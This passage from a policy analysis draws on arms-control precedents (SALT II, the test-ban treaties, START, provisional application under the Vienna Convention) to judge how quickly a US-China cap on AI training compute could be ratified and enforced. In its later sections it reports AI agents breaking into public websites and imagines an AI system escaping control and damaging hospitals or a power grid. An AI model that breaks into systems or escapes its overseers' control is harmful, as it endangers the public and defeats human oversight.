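| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | January 1994 | 24 September 1996 | Not yet | 11,029 by 5 December 2026 | Entry-into-force condition |
| Moscow Treaty | November 2001 | 24 May 2002 | 1 June 2003 | 373 | Domestic consent |
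| New START | April 2009 | 8 April 2010 | 5 February 2011 | 303 | Negotiation, narrowly |

### Where the time went

Negotiation was usually the longest stage, even for treaties known for speed. EBSCO's *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Signed* recounts that the final talks on the Limited Test Ban Treaty opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and produced a text in ten days. But the American, British and Soviet governments had been discussing a ban since 1958. The INF talks lasted seven years, partly because the Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983 over American missiles arriving in Europe. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, formal talks did not resume until March 1985. The START talks stopped over the same dispute.

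For six of the treaties, the date of the Senate's consent roughly divides the wait after signature into the time for American approval and the time for all later steps.

| Treaty | Days from signature to Senate consent | Days from consent to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 50 | 16 |
| ABM Treaty | 69 | 61 |
| INF Treaty | 171 | 5 |
| New START | 258 | 45 |
| Moscow Treaty | 286 | 87 |
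| START I | 428 | 795 |

For every treaty except START I, more of the wait came before the Senate vote than after it. Some of the wait before the vote was due to the president, who needs time to prepare the documents. A fixed date can speed up approval. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2012), the INF Treaty made slow progress until Reagan was about to meet Gorbachev in Moscow at the end of May 1988. The Senate then approved it 93 to 5, and it took effect five days later.

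Two agreements from 1972 allow a rare comparison between a treaty, which needed the Senate's consent, and an executive agreement approved by both houses of Congress. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement on offensive missiles on the same day. According to official dates reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the Senate consented to the treaty after 69 days, while Congress took 127 days to approve the Interim Agreement. Nixon did not ratify the treaty until the day Congress approved the Interim Agreement, and both took effect three days later.

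The agreement that needed only simple majorities took longer to win approval, but it was also more controversial, because it let the Soviet Union keep more missile launchers than the United States. A president who chose the two-house route for an AI cap could not count on saving time, though one comparison can't show that this route is generally slower.

### START I and the Soviet successor states

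START I took more than three years to enter into force because one of its two parties ceased to exist. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, about 70 percent of the strategic nuclear weapons that the treaty covered were based in Russia, and the rest were in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Russia wanted to take over the treaty alone, but the other three objected. In May 1992 all four signed the Lisbon Protocol with the United States, which made the four states parties to START I. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus also agreed to give up their nuclear weapons and join the NPT.

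The US Senate consented to START in October 1992, and Russia's parliament approved it a month later. But Russia said it would not exchange ratification documents until Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had joined the NPT. Belarus joined in July 1993 and Kazakhstan in February 1994.

Ukraine took longer. Its parliament approved START in November 1993 on condition that Ukraine could keep some of the weapons and receive security guarantees. It dropped the conditions in February 1994, after Russia and the United States had agreed to provide compensation and assurances, but it did not approve joining the NPT until November 1994. The Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance* records that Ukraine submitted its NPT document on 5 December 1994 and that the five countries brought START into force the same day. By then 761 days had passed since the Russian parliament's vote, more than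 three-fifths of the whole wait, and a faster vote in the US Senate would not have shortened that period.

A cap agreed by the United States and China could also be delayed if either government refused to start until other places had joined, since it would have to wait for the slowest of them. Either might refuse because American companies also build data centres abroad and Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. MIRI suggests a way to avoid this delay for Taiwan, which is not a party to the NPT but accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

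### The test ban's list of 44

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has a much stricter condition. It takes effect 180 days after all 44 states named in an annex have ratified it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, these were the states that had nuclear power or research reactors and belonged to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty. The rule prevents the ban from starting until all the countries most likely to be able to build a bomb have joined, but it also gives each of them a veto.

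According to *History of the Treaty*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), India objected to the rule during the talks, calling it unprecedented and contrary to customary law. By May 2025, 178 countries had ratified the treaty. Nine of the 44 are not among them: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, the United States and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. Supporters of the treaty have held conferences every two years since 1999 to speed up its entry into force. A paper for the 2025 conference, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025), called it regrettable that the nuclear powers still outside the treaty had made no tangible progress since the previous conference.

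The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can enter into force only after all 44 states named in it ratify, which is a demanding rule. If each of *n* states ratifies with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all of them ratify is *p*^*n*. With *p* at 95 percent, two states will both ratify about 90 percent of the time, but 44 states will all ratify only about 10 percent of the time. Real governments don't decide independently, and some of the nine named states that have not ratified may be waiting for each other.

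The delay has also limited verification. The treaty's organisation has about 90 percent of its 337 planned monitoring stations and laboratories in operation, but it cannot carry out on-site inspections until the treaty is in force.

Other treaties have avoided giving so many countries a veto. The Chemical Weapons Convention was set to enter into force 180 days after any 65 countries had ratified it. Hungary became the 65th in October 1996. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Chemical Weapons Convention to enter into force in April 1997* (1996) noted that neither the United States nor Russia, the only countries that openly possessed chemical weapons, had ratified by then. Both did so in 1997. A rule like this risks bringing a treaty into force without the countries that matter most.

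To enter into force, the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention each needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, plus a set number of other countries. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect on the day those three deposited their ratifications, which were the last it needed. An AI treaty could require only American and Chinese ratification and let other countries join later.

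### Sixteen years to settle verification

Of the treaties in the table that entered into force, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty took the longest to do so, even though it had only two parties and they agreed on it within months. It banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. According to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, the original text confined tests to named sites and required each side to share data on the sites' geology.

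According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the two countries had to agree on a verification system before the treaty could be ratified, and they ran joint experiments to assess each other's ways of measuring an explosion. They signed a new verification protocol on 1 June 1990, and the treaty entered into force 193 days later. Both governments had said in 1976 that they would observe the limit in the meantime.

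A training-compute limit is more like this treaty than like a ban on atmospheric tests, because inspectors would have to measure a quantity, and a training run slightly above the cap would look much like one slightly below it. MIRI suggests that a treaty could leave out many inspection details, as the NPT did by leaving the IAEA to settle them with each country. This would make the text quicker to negotiate. But if senators or Chinese leaders wanted to see the inspection rules before ratifying, the time saved in negotiation would be lost between signature and ratification.

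### How failed treaties change the average

Ten of the thirteen treaties in the first table entered into force, after an average of 1,154 days. Without the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the average would be 614 days. The median for all ten, which is less sensitive to one extreme case, is about 490 days, or sixteen months.

These figures make ratification look faster than it is because they leave out the three treaties that have never entered into force. An average cannot include those treaties, because their waits have no end date, but a median can count them as longer than the middle value. The median for all thirteen treaties is then 1,080 days, almost three years. Some apparent failures may turn out to be very long delays, as with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which would have looked like a failure in 1989 but later entered into force.

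SALT II stalled in the Senate, but the Senate approved START II by 87 votes to 4 in January 1996, three years after signature. Part of that delay arose because the Senate would not fully consider START II until START I had entered into force. Russia's parliament delayed its vote until April 2000 because of the treaty's cost and disputes over American military action in Iraq and Yugoslavia. It then made entry into force depend on American approval of several agreements on missile defence. Bill Clinton never sent those agreements to the Senate because he expected it to reject them, and Russia abandoned START II in 2002 when the United States left the ABM Treaty.

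Even the longer median leaves out talks that never produced a treaty. Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed on a framework for START III in 1997, but their negotiators never finished the text. A list of signed treaties therefore can't be used to estimate the chance that an AI negotiation would lead to a signed treaty.

### What the fast cases shared

The Limited Test Ban, ABM and INF treaties were the fastest to take effect, all within six months of signature. Each had only two or three negotiating parties, and none needed ratification by a long list of other countries.

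The Limited Test Ban Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty were fairly short and set limits that each side could check from outside the other's territory. Instruments abroad could detect atmospheric explosions, and satellites could observe missile defences. The Limited Test Ban Treaty was easier to check because it left out underground tests, which had long been the subject of disagreement over inspections.

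The INF Treaty entered into force quickly even though it was complex. It had 17 articles, a large exchange of data, and separate protocols on inspections and the destruction of missiles. Inspectors from each country could visit the other's missile sites, sometimes at short notice. The two governments had settled those rules before signing, and the Moscow summit gave the Senate a deadline. The later Moscow Treaty had two parties, one numerical limit and no verification provisions, yet it took 373 days to enter into force.

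A short text and few parties therefore help a treaty enter into force quickly, but they don't guarantee it. Important matters still to be settled after signature seem to be a better warning of delay. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty still lacked an adequate verification system, START I acquired new parties, and START II became tied to a dispute over missile defence.

A training cap could have two parties and a short text, but it would be hard to check because satellites can find a large data centre but cannot count the operations inside it. A freeze on building large data centres would be closer to the 1972 Interim Agreement, which froze the construction of missile launchers. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022), satellites verified that agreement without inspectors on the ground. Such a freeze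 might be quicker to settle, but developers could keep training larger models on the chips they already had.

### A cap signed in July 2027

The table shows when a treaty limiting training compute would enter into force if the American and Chinese presidents signed it on 1 July 2027 and it then took as long as one of six earlier treaties. These are the six that began as agreements between Washington and Moscow alone and later entered into force.

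| Precedent | Days after signature | Date the cap would take effect | Before March 2028? | Before the new president on 20 January 2029? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty (fastest) | 130 | 8 November 2027 | Yes | Yes |
| INF Treaty | 176 | 24 December 2027 | Yes | Yes |
| New START | 303 | 29 April 2028 | No | Yes |
| Moscow Treaty | 373 | 8 July 2028 | No | Yes |
| START I | 1,223 | 5 November 2030 | No | No |
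| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (slowest) | 6,005 | 9 December 2043 | No | No |

Only the two shortest waits would put the cap in force before March 2028, OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. The median of the six waits is 338 days, which would put the cap in force on 3 June 2028, about three months after OpenAI's target but more than seven months before the next president takes office. If SALT II and START II are included, the median falls between the waits for the Moscow Treaty and START I, which would put the cap in force between July 2028 and November 2030.

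The signing date is probably the most optimistic part of this example, because Washington and Beijing have not begun to negotiate a cap. If they started in January 2027 and took as long as the negotiators of the ABM Treaty, they would sign in about July 2029, after the next president had taken office. The New START talks took only a year, but those negotiators could adapt an inspection system that the United States and Russia had already used for 15 years. Even if AI negotiators matched that pace and signed on 1 January 2028, an approval process as long as New START's would delay the cap until 30 October 2028, less than three months before the change of president.

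## Whether the Senate would consent in time

A cap signed in July 2027 could follow one of those timetables only if two-thirds of the Senate supported it. When all hundred senators are present, 34 can block a treaty. This rule was an obstacle to Jimmy Carter's SALT II treaty in 1979, even though his party held 58 seats. The Senate never voted on the treaty, yet the United States and the Soviet Union kept to most of its limits for years.

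### The treaty Carter signed

Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979, after more than six years of talks. The treaty was due to last through 1985. Its main ceilings, listed by the Federation of American Scientists, were the same for both countries.

| Weapons covered | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| Launchers of long-range missiles, plus heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 at the end of 1981 |
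| Launchers of missiles with several separately aimed warheads, plus bombers carrying long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 |
| Launchers of missiles with several separately aimed warheads | 1,200 |
| Land-based launchers of such missiles | 820 |

Each country could also introduce only one new type of land-based long-range missile. At signing, the Soviet Union had 2,504 launchers and bombers and the United States had 2,283. The lower overall ceiling would have required the Soviet Union to remove 254 and the United States to remove 33.

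### Why the Senate never voted

SALT II faced opposition in the Senate before it was signed. Papers Past's *Carter has uphill fight ahead over S.A.L.T. II*, a newspaper report from May 1979, quotes the Republican leader, Howard Baker, and a hawkish Democrat, Henry Jackson, predicting that the Senate would amend the treaty. Amendments would almost certainly have meant lengthy new talks with Moscow.

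Verification was one of the main disputes. The United States planned to check the treaty with satellites and by intercepting the radio signals that missiles send back during tests. But after the revolution in Iran, it had just lost two listening posts that monitored Soviet tests. The treaty banned encrypting test signals only where this would impede verification, which left room to argue about which signals mattered. John Glenn, a Democrat, proposed stricter conditions. The Foreign Relations Committee voted on them in secret because they touched on intelligence equipment, according to *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd*, a 1979 press report in the CIA Reading Room.

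A dispute unrelated to missiles then delayed the treaty by several weeks. At the end of August, Frank Church, the Democrat who chaired the committee, announced that American intelligence had found a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba. Church supported the treaty, but he postponed the committee's hearings and said the Senate would not approve it while the brigade remained. Soviet troops had been in Cuba since the early 1960s, and Carter failed to get the brigade removed.

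On 9 November the committee recommended the treaty by 9 votes to 6, with Glenn against. The same split in the full Senate would have produced 60 votes, seven too few. In December the Armed Services Committee adopted a hostile report, and Carter had to answer a letter of concern from 19 senators (Carter, 1979, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate*). The majority leader, Robert Byrd, supported the treaty but had other business to finish, including a tax on oil profits. He thought the final vote might come weeks or months into 1980 (CIA Reading Room, *Senate SALT Debate Not Seen Likely to Begin This Year*).

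The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December. On 3 January 1980, 199 days after the signing, Carter asked Byrd to delay the debate. The White House (1980) said he still believed ratification was in the national interest, but that the invasion had made it "inappropriate at this time" to consider the treaty.

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan may not have decided SALT II's fate. Edward Rowny, a general who had represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks and later opposed the treaty, thought it had already stalled. In an interview the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers published as *Edward L. Rowny*, he estimated that it had about 55 votes. According to a January 1980 press report in the CIA Reading Room, the treaty's supporters disagreed about whether it had been moribund before the invasion. The administration had hoped for a vote in early spring, so it still had some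 time to win over undecided senators. But SALT II probably lacked the 67 votes it needed in December 1979, and the invasion made them much harder to get.

### Limits kept without ratification

International law already required the United States and the Soviet Union not to defeat the purpose of a treaty they had signed, but with SALT II both went further. In 1980 Carter announced that the United States would comply with the treaty as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement.

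Ronald Reagan had criticised the treaty during the 1980 campaign. Two weeks after the election, Carter spent part of their White House meeting urging him to honour it, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. In May 1982 Reagan said he would do nothing to undercut the agreement if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. He kept to this in 1985, when he decided to retire a missile submarine so that a new one would not take the United States over the ceiling of 1,200.

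Reagan's administration accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty's terms by encrypting test signals and introducing a second new land-based missile, the SS-25. The Soviet government replied that the SS-25 was a modernised version of an older missile, which the treaty allowed. Reagan declared in 1984 and again in 1985 that the Soviet Union had broken its political commitment, but he continued to observe the limits.

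In May 1986 Reagan announced that the SALT II treaty would no longer govern American decisions about nuclear forces. On 28 November the Air Force put its 131st bomber with cruise missiles into service, which took the United States over the treaty's ceiling of 1,320. The next year the House of Representatives passed a spending bill that would have restored the ceiling, but a Senate committee removed the provision by 13 votes to 12, as the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Panel Cuts SALT Out of Money Bill* reported.

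So the limits lasted almost seven and a half years after signature, including eleven months after the treaty itself would have expired. They also stayed in place under a president who had campaigned against them. The informal arrangement largely stopped both countries from going above the ceilings, but the Soviet Union never made the cut to 2,250 that ratification would have required, which meant giving up weapons it already had.

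The ceilings also held better than the rules on missile types and test signals, probably because satellites could count launchers. A cap on AI training is more like the disputed rules, because satellites cannot detect how many operations a training run uses.

### The votes of 1999 and 2010

The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Bill Clinton submitted it in 1997, and Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to take it up for two years while Democrats kept demanding action. In the autumn of 1999 Republican leaders offered a vote with less than two weeks' notice, and the Democrats accepted before they had enough votes to approve the treaty.

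Opponents argued that very small tests would escape detection and that the United States might one day need to test its own warheads. When defeat looked certain, Clinton and 62 senators asked for a postponement, but a few Republicans would not agree. On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, with one senator voting "present". Only four Republicans supported it.

Barack Obama prepared more carefully for New START in 2010. According to the Council for a Livable World, the Foreign Relations Committee approved the resolution of ratification 14 to 4 that September, with three Republicans in favour. Republicans on the committee wanted assurances on missile defence, verification and the upkeep of the nuclear arsenal. Obama promised more than $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads, and wrote to Senate leaders that he would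 complete his planned missile defences in Europe. The Senate added a condition that he seek talks with Russia on tactical nuclear weapons. On 22 December it approved the treaty 71 to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour.

| Treaty | Seats held by the president's party | Committee vote | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II, 1979 | 58 | 9–6 | None |
| INF Treaty, 1988 | 46 | 17–2 | 93–5 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1999 | 45 | None | 48–51 |
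| New START, 2010 | 58 | 14–4 | 71–26 |

The number of Senate seats the president's party holds doesn't decide the result. Reagan won by far the most votes, for the INF Treaty, while his party was in the minority, because most Republicans trusted him on defence and Democrats already favoured arms control. The treaty was also easy to defend because it required the Soviet Union to destroy about twice as many missiles as the United States. Even so, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee spent 21 days on hearings and debate (Los Angeles Times, *Senate Panel Approves INF Treaty, 17-2*).

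Obama's method of winning Senate votes for New START would be harder to use for AI. He promised money for warhead factories, which did not breach the treaty, and Russia could tolerate it. If a president won votes for a training cap by promising the Pentagon new data centres, China would see the United States preparing for a quick exit from the agreement.

### The Senate from January 2027

Before the midterm elections of November 2026, Republicans held 53 Senate seats and the Democratic caucus held 47. *Midterms map shows Senate before and after* (Stanton and Bickerton, 2026) listed seven Democratic gains on the morning after the vote, with Alaska and Mississippi undecided. Democrats won both. They will have a majority of 56 to 44 from January, according to figures in *The New Shape of the Senate* (Kondik, 2026).

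The elections therefore reduced the number of Republican votes a treaty would need from 20 to 11, provided every Democrat supports it. Each Democrat who votes no raises that number by one.

| Democrats in favour, out of 56 | Republicans needed, out of 44 | Share of Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 11 | 25% |
| 50 | 17 | 39% |
| 45 | 22 | 50% |
| 34 | 33 | 75% |

An agreement submitted to both houses would need only four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to end debate, plus a majority in the House.

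The new Democratic majority will also choose the committee chairs and control the Senate's timetable, so a Republican chairman could not hold up an AI treaty as Helms held up the test ban. But Kondik counts 18 Democratic senators from states that Donald Trump won in 2024, and some of them may not want to defend a deal with China at the next election.

The 11 Republicans would be harder to find without Trump's support. Only three Republican senators will represent states that he won by less than ten points. The other 41 probably have more to fear from a challenger in their own party than from a Democrat. If Trump asked for their votes, many could follow him safely, as Republicans followed Reagan. If he or his successor as party leader opposed the treaty, few would have a reason to support it.

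### What senators have said

On 23 September 2026, the day before Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington, Chris Van Hollen and 16 other Democratic senators wrote to Trump calling for a formal agreement with China on how developers build, test and use the most advanced AI models. According to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), they also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development. They wanted technical means of checking compliance and cited the nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union as a precedent. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* quotes their warning that the two countries "cannot delay" diplomacy.

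The letter's signatories made up just over a third of Senate Democrats at the time. Others may agree with them, but signing a letter is much easier than voting for a cap with penalties and Chinese inspectors. The signatories asked for a "formal agreement", which need not be a Senate-ratified treaty. The summit produced the incident channel, which fell well short of their request.

Many Democrats also distrust Trump's dealings with China. On the day of the letter, their leader, Chuck Schumer, accused him of "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race". Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Elizabeth Warren, who signed the letter, appeared with Schumer to demand tighter controls on chip exports. Someone can consistently want both chip controls and a mutual cap, but Democrats who think Trump gives too much away would examine his treaty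 closely, and some would vote against it.

No Republican signed the letter, though several have worried publicly about AI:

- Josh Hawley of Missouri wants the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers that include loss of human control. He wrote a bill for this with a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal.
- John Kennedy of Louisiana proposed requiring a "kill switch" in advanced models. Another Republican, Rand Paul, blocked his attempt to pass the bill quickly, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul suggested a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead.
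- Todd Young of Indiana pressed the White House for more oversight and warned of AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and power grids, as reported by Gold (2026), in *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*.

These proposals are for domestic safety rules, and none would require the United States to train smaller models. Even if all three senators voted for a treaty, it would still need eight more Republican votes. Steve Daines of Montana, who leaves the Senate in January, praised Trump's talks with Xi in September but told reporters it was "very important that we continue to lead", according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026).

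Republican leaders have been even less receptive. In September Trump called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a hoax. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected any moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). A mutual cap partly answers Johnson's objection, since China would have to stop too, but only for people who believe inspectors would catch China cheating.

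Some Republicans already support one of the tools those inspectors would need. Tom Cotton of Arkansas, one of the Senate's firmest opponents of Beijing, has a bill that would require location tracking on advanced chips, though his aim is to stop smuggling to China. The bill has strong support in both parties, and a House committee approved a similar version 42 to 0.

### Could a shock change the count?

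Supporters of a treaty can argue that present opinions matter little because a serious AI accident would change them. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, observes that the parties now work together most often in crises. He cites the large spending bills and the gun safety law that Congress passed after the pandemic and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol.

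The events of September 2026 were a small test of this argument. AI agents had broken into public websites, and current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that the companies' products might threaten human survival. Senators from both parties called for action. But *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by 29 September the main bipartisan talks on an AI safety bill, between Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, had stalled. Alarm alone had not produced even a domestic law, although a more damaging incident might have had more effect and the approaching election left little time.

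Shocks have both helped and hindered arms control. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened the American and Soviet governments, and within a year the Senate had approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty by 80 votes to 19. After the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, the Senate put off its vote on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until the following March, and the first talks on limiting long-range missiles began more than a year late. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 kept SALT II from reaching a Senate vote.

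The missile crisis made nuclear war seem the main danger, one that Washington and Moscow shared. The two invasions made the Soviet Union seem the danger, which hurt treaties that relied on Soviet promises. An AI shock could have either effect. If an American company's system escaped control and damaged hospitals in both countries, senators might see a shared problem. If a Chinese system shut down an American power grid, many would want to build stronger AI faster. Investigators might need months to establish who was responsible, and senators would probably form opinions before then. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan could also end an AI treaty's chances in the Senate, even if AI played no part in the blockade.

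A helpful shock would also have to come early enough. The test ban talks were already four years old when the missile crisis came, whereas Washington and Beijing have no draft of a training cap to start from. If the Senate took as long over a cap signed on 1 July 2027 as it took over New START, it would vote in mid-March 2028, during the presidential primaries. Byrd complained in 1979 that Republican presidential candidates were turning SALT II into a partisan issue. Candidates in 2028 could do the same to an agreement with China, and 34 senators would be enough to block it.

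## Whether interim agreements and provisional application can bridge the gap

If a treaty limiting training compute took the median time to enter into force, developers would have about eleven months after signature to train the models it was meant to prevent. International law offers three ways to restrain governments in the meantime. Signing a treaty creates a limited duty not to undermine it. Governments can also agree to apply the treaty provisionally, or bring a simpler interim agreement into force while they finish the main one.

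| Bridge | What it obliges a government to do | How it normally ends |
|---|---|---|
| Duty after signature (Vienna Convention, Article 18) | Avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose | The treaty enters into force, or the government makes clear it will not join |
| Provisional application (Article 25) | Carry out the whole treaty, or the parts the governments choose | The treaty enters into force, or the government gives notice that it will not join |
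| Interim agreement | Whatever the agreement's own text requires | It expires, a fuller agreement replaces it, or a party withdraws |

### What a signature already obliges

Article 18 applies without any further agreement. A government can end the duty by making clear that it will not ratify, as George W. Bush's administration did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

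The duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose before it takes effect is narrower than a duty to comply with it. A country that has signed a treaty to scrap missiles can usually keep them until the treaty is in force, because it can still scrap them later. A training cap is different because a government can't reliably undo a training run once copies of the model exist. One enormous run just before the cap takes effect might therefore defeat the treaty's purpose, while a run slightly over the limit probably would not. Legal disputes over the cases in between could last longer than the run itself.

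In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to observe two new missile agreements from the day of signature rather than rely on this general duty. According to statements published with the *Interim Agreement*, the Soviet delegation proposed this on 6 May and the American delegation accepted two weeks later. Either side could end the standstill by announcing that it would not ratify or approve the agreements. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird soon ordered a halt to construction at a missile defence site in Montana, as the Office of Legal Counsel recorded that June.

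### Applying a treaty before it is in force

Under Article 25, governments can agree to apply a treaty provisionally, either in the treaty itself or in some other way, such as an exchange of letters. The article is short, and the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, tried to fill in the details in its *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021). The guide is not binding, but it mostly describes existing law.

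The guide mainly clarifies that provisional application normally creates a binding obligation. A government that breaks a provisionally applied cap is responsible under international law, as it would be for breaking any other obligation. It cannot use its domestic law as an excuse unless the governments agreed in advance that domestic law would limit the obligation. Under the guide, Article 46's narrow exception for invalid consent also covers provisional application.

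Provisional application is much easier to leave than a treaty in force. The Commission considered adding the notice period that the Vienna Convention sets for leaving treaties with no exit clause, but decided against it. A government can therefore stop as soon as it notifies the others, unless the text requires more. It can also suspend application in response to a serious breach and resume once the other side has corrected the breach. That would suit an AI cap, because a government that caught its rival cheating could respond without waiting.

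Governments can apply only part of a treaty before ratification, such as the articles that set up monitoring. The United States and China could let inspectors start counting chips at signature and delay the cap until ratification. They could also apply the whole treaty before ratification, as Britain and the European Union did with the trade agreement they signed on 30 December 2020 and began applying two days later.

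The Commission warns that provisional application is neither a substitute for entry into force nor "a means of bypassing domestic procedures". In practice it can last a long time. The guide mentions commodity agreements that never entered into force but that governments kept applying provisionally past their planned end dates.

### Three arms control cases

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus, while the United States was threatening air strikes. The convention would not bind Syria for another 30 days, so the government declared that it would apply the terms provisionally until then. Inspectors arrived on 1 October and were supervising the destruction of equipment within a week.

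The legal basis was weak because the convention does not provide for provisional application. The International Law Commission says other parties must expressly accept a declaration like Syria's, but they merely did not object. The threat of force and a UN Security Council resolution probably contributed more to the speed than the declaration did. Syria also failed to declare everything it had, and international investigators later blamed its government for another sarin attack, in 2017.

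The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed it in November 1990, but the Soviet Union broke up before it took effect, and some of the new states were slow to ratify. The governments agreed to apply it provisionally from 17 July 1992, which put the limits and inspections into operation 115 days before the treaty formally entered into force. Provisional application made up for slow ratification in other countries and did not bypass the US Senate, which had consented in November 1991.

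New START shows how little of a treaty governments may choose to apply provisionally. A section of its protocol took effect provisionally when Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed the treaty in April 2010, but that section mainly covered preparations. The weapons ceilings and inspections had to wait until the treaty entered into force. The previous treaty, START I, had expired in December 2009. The two presidents had promised to continue in its spirit, but their promise did not give inspectors access to missile bases, and inspections stopped for more than a year.

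### The Yukos case

In 1994, Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, but it never ratified the treaty. Article 45 required signatories to apply the treaty provisionally "to the extent" that doing so did not conflict with their constitutions, laws or regulations. Russia ended its provisional application in 2009.

By then the former majority shareholders of Yukos, a Russian oil company that the government had broken up over tax claims, had begun arbitration under the treaty. Russia argued that its law did not allow arbitrators to decide such disputes, so it had never been obliged to apply that part of the treaty. The arbitrators held instead that Article 45 required only that Russian law allow provisional application in general, which it did. In 2014 they awarded the shareholders about $50 billion.

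A Dutch district court cancelled the awards in 2016. It read Article 45 as applying to each provision separately and found the arbitration clause incompatible with Russian law. An appeal court reinstated the awards in 2020. It agreed that a state could exclude individual provisions, but only if the state's law barred provisional application of that kind of provision. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld this reading in 2021 and rejected Russia's last appeal in October 2025.

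A clause like Article 45 would be risky in an AI treaty. If the United States agreed to apply a cap only as far as existing American law allowed, it might promise very little about private developers, and Chinese negotiators would have good reason to refuse. But without the clause, the United States could be in breach on the first day if an American company started a large training run and the president had no power to stop it. Congress could remove the problem by passing the domestic ban before provisional application began.

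### The 1972 freeze on missile launchers

A separate interim agreement avoids some of these difficulties because negotiators can write it to fit what each government can do immediately. In the best-known example from arms control, the United States and the Soviet Union had been discussing nuclear weapons since 1969 without agreeing on offensive missiles. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, they broke the deadlock in May 1971 by settling for a partial limit on offensive weapons alongside a treaty on missile defences. The partial limit still took another year to negotiate.

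The resulting agreement stopped each country from starting new silos for long-range land-based missiles after 1 July 1972. It also capped missile launchers on submarines. Koplow (1989), in *Constitutional Bait and Switch*, gives the numbers:

| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| On submarines | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |

Each country could add submarine launchers, up to a total of 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, if it retired the same number of older launchers. Both could finish silos already under construction. The agreement lasted five years, and either party could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

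Secretary of State William Rogers recommended sending the agreement to both houses of Congress because it was limited in scope and duration, according to a letter from the State Department (1972). The Soviet advantage in launchers worried many senators. Senator Henry Jackson proposed an amendment asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. According to a newspaper editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972), the administration backed the proposal to placate hardline critics.

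The Senate adopted Jackson's amendment by 56 votes to 35. The House accepted the amended resolution by 308 to 4 (Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 594* (1972)), and Nixon signed it on 30 September. The amendment left the interim agreement unchanged but showed negotiators what Congress would expect next. When Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed on the outline of SALT II in 1974, they gave both countries the same ceiling. Congress could use a vote on an AI freeze in the same way, for example by demanding inspections in the later treaty. China would then learn early what the Senate wanted, though it might find the demands unacceptable.

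### Keeping the freeze alive after it expired

The Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes the agreement as a "holding action" that gave negotiators time. Five years was not enough to finish SALT II. In May 1977, a press report in Papers Past said that considerable work remained and that the two countries might extend the October deadline.

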